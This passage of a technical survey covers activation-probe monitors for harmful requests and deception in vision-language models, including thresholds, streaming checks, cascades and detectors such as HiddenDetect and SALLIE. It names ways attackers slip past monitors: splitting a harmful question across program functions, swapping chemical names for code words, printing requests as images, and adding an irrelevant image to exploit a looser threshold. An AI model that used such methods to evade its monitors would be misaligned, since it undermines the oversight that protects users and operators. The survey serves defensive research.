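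A probe could also read the response and the image together. *Vroom-Vroom at SHROOM-Visions* (2026) describes a hallucination probe that improved greatly when its response tokens could attend to averaged groups of image tokens. Such a probe might detect that the image tokens indicate red while the answer is green. But the same mismatch could arise if the model failed to carry the colour from the image through to the answer, so the probe might confuse lies with honest mistakes. Comparing the two cells with false answers would show whether it does.

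Another control could pair the photograph with a false caption. *Do Multimodal LLMs See Before They Read?* (2026) tests models on deliberate conflicts between images and text. A model that relies on the caption gives a false answer without lying, so a deception probe should not flag that answer.

The researchers should set the threshold using honest answers to the same tempting prompts as well as ordinary questions about images, because Apollo's probe fired more on honest text about deception than on unrelated chat. They should also train some probes on text alone and test them unchanged on the photographs. If those probes fail while probes trained on images succeed, the model represents the lie in a way that the text-only probes did not learn to detect.

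## Running a harm monitor: timing, thresholds and cost

In a live service, the readout also determines when a monitor can act. Suppose again that a user uploads a photo of a door lock and asks how to open it without a key. The model processes the whole prompt in one pass and then writes its response one token at a time.

| Moment | Readouts available | What the service can still do |
|---|---|---|
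| After the prompt is processed | Last prompt token, or any pooling rule over the prompt | Refuse before the user sees anything |
| At each response token | Running mean, attention, moving average or window | Stop the rest of the response |
| After the response | Mean over the whole response, last response token, follow-up question | Withhold the response, if the user has not seen it yet |

### What each check can miss

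A check on the prompt acts earliest, but some attacks are hard to recognise at that point. Cunningham and colleagues describe attackers who scattered the pieces of a harmful question across the functions of a computer program, then told the model to join the pieces and answer. These attacks often became detectable only when the model started to reassemble the question. A check on the response alone can miss other attacks, because an attacker can tell the model to replace chemical names with code words.

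Anthropic therefore replaced its separate prompt and response classifiers with one that reads the response together with the prompt. Testers found two serious vulnerabilities in the new system in 226,000 attempts, compared with 13 in 695,000 for the older one. At the older rate, 226,000 attempts would have produced about four, so the difference could be chance. The argument for reading both texts supports the change better than this result does. A probe on response tokens already gets some information about the prompt through attention.

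Waiting for the full response gives the monitor the most evidence, but the user sees nothing in the meantime. Guan, Chen and Pan (2026), in *When Do Model Internals Help?*, tested this on a text-only 14-billion-parameter model that had lost much of its safety training through later fine-tuning. They held back each response and replaced it with a refusal if a probe flagged it. Successful jailbreaks fell from 50% to 4.2%, while refusals of harmless requests rose from 10.8% to 12.4%.

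### Why repeated checks raise more false alarms

Each check during generation gives a harmless response another chance to trigger an alarm. If the monitor runs every 32 characters, a response of 3,200 characters gets 100 checks. If each check had an independent 0.1% chance of a false alarm, the chance for the whole response would be 9.5%. Overlap between checks usually lowers this figure, as it does with neighbouring tokens, but the figure can't fall below the false-alarm rate of any single check.

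A service that stops a response at the first alarm is effectively acting on the highest pooled score so far, whatever the pooling rule. A running mean is most vulnerable to a single high score at the start, when it covers few tokens. If the first response token scores 3 and the next nine score 0, the mean starts at 3 and falls to 0.3 by the tenth token. With a threshold of 1, checking at every token stops the response at the first token, while checking only after ten tokens raises no alarm.

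Developers should therefore base the threshold on the highest score that each harmless response reaches at any check. Guan and colleagues set theirs this way, aiming to flag 5% of harmless responses. A developer can also make the monitor wait for a minimum number of tokens.

### Four readouts during generation

Guan and colleagues compared four probes on one layer of Qwen2.5-32B, a text-only model. They trained the probes on 20,000 labelled exchanges and tested them on the model's own responses to two kinds of jailbreak. The baseline was Qwen3Guard, a separate 4-billion-parameter model that reads the text. The first column of results covers complete responses, and the others cover checks every 32 characters.

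| Monitor | AUROC, complete response | Harmful responses caught | Median point of first alarm | Harmless responses flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.982 | 90.8% | 29% of the way through | 8.1% |
| Last token | 0.972 | 61.8% | 26% | 14.5% |
| Windowed maximum, 16 tokens | 0.971 | 91.3% | 14% | 1.7% |
| Attention | 0.965 | 82.4% | 15% | 4.7% |
| Qwen3Guard | 0.996 | 94.8% | 3% | 5.8% |

The mean probe worked best on complete responses, but the windowed maximum worked better during generation. It caught about as many harmful responses as the mean, caught them earlier, and flagged far fewer harmless ones. The last-token probe was trained on the ends of complete responses, so reading whichever token came last at each check probably hurt its performance.

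The false alarm rates are uncertain because the streaming thresholds were set using only 28 harmless responses. The mean and last-token probes were trained for 200 passes over the data and the other two for one, so the attention probe may have been undertrained. The alarm times do not show whether the alarm came before the harmful part of the response.

The windowed maximum also outperformed the mean when the text came from another model. When Qwen2.5-32B read responses written by a 1.5-billion-parameter model, the AUROC was 0.962 for the windowed maximum and 0.844 for the mean.

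Compute is little reason to prefer one readout over another, because even the attention probe needed only about 9 million operations per exchange, compared with 3.4 trillion for Qwen3Guard. This saving disappears if a second model has to process the text just to produce activations.

### HiddenDetect and the readiness to refuse

Harm monitors for VLMs mostly check the prompt. Jiang, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *HiddenDetect*, describe an early design that reads only the last prompt token and needs no trained classifier. It works as follows:

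1. **List refusal words.** Collect about 20 tokens that are common when the model refuses or recognises danger, such as "sorry" and "illegal".
2. **Convert activations to word scores.** At each layer, multiply the last token's activation by the matrix that the model normally uses to choose its next word.
3. **Compare.** Compute the cosine similarity between these word scores and a vector that has 1 for each refusal word and 0 for every other word.
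4. **Combine layers.** Add up the similarities over a chosen range of layers, using the area under their curve.

The method selects layers using only six safe and six unsafe prompts, keeping the range in which the two groups differ more than at the final layer. In LLaVA-1.6-7B, this range was layers 16 to 29. The average AUROC over four test sets was 0.922 for LLaVA, 0.903 for CogVLM and 0.826 for Qwen-VL.

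The choice of layers strongly affected detection. On FigStep, a set of attacks that print a harmful request as a picture, the AUROC in LLaVA was 0.830 with the chosen layers, 0.640 with all layers and 0.502 without the chosen ones. Jiang and colleagues tested only the last token, so their results do not show that it is the best position.

The method measures readiness to refuse, so jailbreaks can suppress its signal, as they can with the last-token probes discussed earlier. In the paper's measurements, the refusal signal was weaker for jailbreaks and peaked at later layers, and it peaked later still when the attack included a generated image. The harmless images also came from a general benchmark of photographs and diagrams, so some of the separation on FigStep may reflect printed text rather than harm.

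### SALLIE and a test of mean pooling

*SALLIE* (Azov, Rivlin and Shtar, 2026) covers jailbreaks and prompt injections (instructions that an attacker plants in material the model reads) in both text and images. Its detector also uses the last prompt token. At each layer, it finds the most similar activations among about 64,000 labelled examples and computes the share that are malicious. It then averages these shares over a range of layers and compares the result with a threshold.

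The number of neighbours, the layers and the threshold can differ between text and image inputs. For Gemma 3 4B, the best settings used the first 17 of 34 layers for text and the last 17 for images. For Phi-3.5-vision, they used layers 0 to 15 for text and 8 to 15 for images. This fits the earlier evidence that a layer chosen on text may not suit images.

Unlike HiddenDetect, this work tests mean pooling over all input positions. The thresholds were meant to flag at most 0.1% of harmless inputs.

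| Model and input | Last token: attacks missed | Last token: harmless flagged | Mean: attacks missed | Mean: harmless flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B, text | 23.2% | 6.0% | 12.3% | 85.7% |
| Gemma 3 4B, images | 29.3% | 0% | 24.2% | 1.7% |
| Phi-3.5-vision, text | 34.3% | 0.5% | 13.6% | 83.0% |
| Phi-3.5-vision, images | 0% | 10.7% | 0% | 40.0% |

The mean was unusable on text at these thresholds, but the test does not show whether it also ranked prompts badly. Nearly all the harmless texts used to set the thresholds were multiple-choice exam questions, whereas the test texts included hotel reviews and general instructions, so the mean may have shifted with the type of text. Azov and colleagues report no AUROC that would distinguish such a shift from a loss of the harm signal.

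On images in Gemma 3, mean pooling did slightly better overall than using the last token, and much better on one kind of attack. The last-token monitor missed all 140 prompt injections from the Astra set, which were rendered as images, while the mean-pooled monitor missed 24% of them. In Phi-3.5-vision, the last-token monitor caught all 140. In SmolVLM2, the monitor missed 72% of image attacks even with settings tuned for that model.

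Azov and colleagues also tested HiddenDetect on LLaVA with a threshold set for 0.1% false alarms. It caught about 6% of image attacks and none from FigStep, although its original AUROC on FigStep images was 0.846. This is another case in which a detector with a fairly high AUROC performed poorly at a strict threshold.

Two other designs are VLMGuard, which reads the last token, and OMNIGUARD, which averages the whole prompt. Only the papers on SALLIE and VLMGuard compare the last token with an average, and in both, the last token does better in most tests. None of the four papers compares the last token with a windowed maximum or learned attention weights.

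### Thresholds when harm is rare

If one request in 10,000 is harmful, a probe that catches 90% of harmful requests with a 1% false positive rate will mostly flag harmless ones. Among a million requests, it flags 90 of the 100 harmful ones and 9,999 harmless ones, or about 111 false alarms for each harmful request it catches. A service that blocked every flagged request would almost always be blocking a legitimate user.

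Suppose a larger classifier checks every request the probe flags. It confirms 95% of the harmful requests it receives and wrongly confirms 1% of the harmless ones.

| Monitor | Requests sent to the classifier | Harmful requests caught, of 100 | Final false alarms | False alarms per harmful request caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe alone | 0 | 90 | 9,999 | 111 |
| Same probe, then classifier | 10,089 | 86 | 100 | 1.2 |
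| Looser probe, then classifier | 50,093 | 93 | 500 | 5.4 |

The looser probe catches 98% of harmful requests and flags 5% of harmless ones. The example assumes that the classifier is no more likely to misclassify these flagged harmless requests than other harmless ones. In practice, the probe and the classifier may misclassify some of the same requests, which would raise the final false alarm rate.

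Small tests cannot confirm false-positive rates this low. SALLIE on Gemma 3 flagged none of 460 harmless images at its image threshold, but the 95% confidence interval for the false-positive rate extends to 0.8%. At 0.8%, there would be about 80 false alarms for every harmful request in the traffic.

### Three versions of a cascade

A cascade sends only some requests from a classifier that uses little compute to one that uses more. Kramár and colleagues use two thresholds. Their cascade allows requests that score below the lower one, flags those above the higher one and sends the rest to Gemini 2.5 Flash.

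This cascade had a lower weighted error than Flash alone at about one fiftieth of the cost. The gain in accuracy is less certain than the saving, because the error bars overlap at most settings and the researchers identified the best settings from the test results.

In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, the requests whose probe scores lie closest to the median go to a language model classifier, and its score is averaged with the probe's. Sending 40% of requests to a fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B worked as well as running that model on all of them. However, no combination of probe and classifier beat the strongest classifier, Llama 3.3 70B, running alone.

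The median rule suited those tests because half the examples were high-stakes, so the median lay between the two classes. In traffic where one request in 10,000 is harmful, the median request is harmless, so the rule would send ordinary requests to the larger model and could miss the harmful ones at the top of the ranking.

Anthropic's cascade sends everything above a single probe threshold to a classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5. The final score weights the probe at 55% and the classifier at 45%. Combining them helps because their errors overlap less than those of two separate text classifiers.

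Cunningham and colleagues ran this system alongside real Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic for a month. The probe sent about 5.5% of the traffic to the classifier, and the final refusal rate was 0.05%, so the classifier ran about 110 times for every refusal. The system used about one eighth as much compute as an earlier cascade whose first stage was a small language model.

Testers found one serious vulnerability in about 198,000 attempts on the new system. At the earlier cascade's rate, they would have found about two, so the result isn't clear evidence that the new system is more robust. But adding the probe reduced compute without an obvious loss of protection.

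### How a cascade changes the choice of readout

A false alarm at the first stage leads to a second check instead of a refusal, but a harmful request that the probe clears never reaches the classifier. The first stage should therefore miss as few attacks as possible at a false positive rate the operator can tolerate, perhaps 5%. A readout that performs poorly at a 0.1% false positive rate may be the best one at 5%, so developers should compare readouts at the rate they plan to use.

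This favours peak rules. Kramár and colleagues trained a probe with a mean and used it with the maximum of a moving average. It flagged too many harmless security conversations to block users directly, but it flagged only 1% of ordinary short coding requests. It missed 3% of known jailbreaks, while the plain mean missed 70%. If security conversations are rare in the traffic, the extra checks could be manageable.

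The compute required also depends on which requests the probe sends to the second classifier. The same probe flagged 13.6% of the very long harmless prompts, and each of those takes a lot of compute to process. In a VLM, the second classifier also has to process the image to correct a mistake about it. A second check during generation may interrupt the response while the user waits.

### Calibration by length and modality

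Changing the threshold can fix a monitor that seems to have failed. Azov and colleagues first used one image threshold, 0.90, for several models. In Phi-3.5-vision, lowering it to 0.68 raised the F1 score from 0.50 to 0.99, with no false alarms on 460 harmless images. In Gemma 4 E2B, which was not used to choose the other settings, lowering it to 0.61 raised F1 from 0.68 to 0.98. The activations and layers stayed the same in both models.

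Because score distributions also change with length, a developer may want a separate threshold for each combination of length and modality. Showing with 95% confidence that one threshold's false positive rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 harmless examples with no false alarms. Three length bands, each with and without images, would therefore require about 18,000 examples.

If prompts with images have a more lenient threshold than text-only prompts, an attacker could get that threshold by attaching an irrelevant picture to a harmful text request. Tests should include harmful text with harmless images, and the service could apply the text-only threshold to the text tokens even when an image is present.

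### Collecting the activations

Reading every layer, as Anthropic's probe does, is manageable while the model is running. The probe can add each layer's contribution to a running total as the model computes that layer, so it doesn't have to store the activations from all the layers.

Training a probe takes more storage than running one because developers usually save the activations and read them many times. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of a model with 46 layers and 4,096 numbers per activation. At two bytes per number, its activations take about 377 kilobytes per token, so 100,000 exchanges of 1,000 tokens would take about 38 terabytes. Saving only the last token's activations or the average over each exchange would cut this to about 38 gigabytes, but the developer couldn't train a windowed or attention probe on the saved data.

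Caching can also cause problems in deployment. Services often reuse earlier computation when a conversation continues, but the usual cache stores what the attention layers need, not the activations that a probe reads. A last-token probe still works because the model computes activations for a new last token each turn. A probe that averages over the whole conversation must save its own running totals, or it will miss an image from an earlier turn.

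A complex classifier can take longer to run than the model. In SALLIE on Gemma 3, the model took 174 milliseconds to process 1,000 tokens, but searching the stored examples for an image input took another 1,024 milliseconds. The stored image examples filled 10.4 gigabytes. Compressing each activation to 64 numbers reduced the search to under 50 milliseconds and the storage to about 0.3 gigabytes, with nearly the same accuracy.

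### Probes in service

Google and Anthropic have deployed probes, and OpenAI has described a two-stage system. According to Cunningham and colleagues, the first stage of OpenAI's system is a fast classifier that decides whether the content concerns biology. This classifier is not necessarily an activation probe.

The main published tests of the Google and Anthropic probes use text, so they don't show whether the deployed probes read image tokens or how well they detect harm that appears only in an image.
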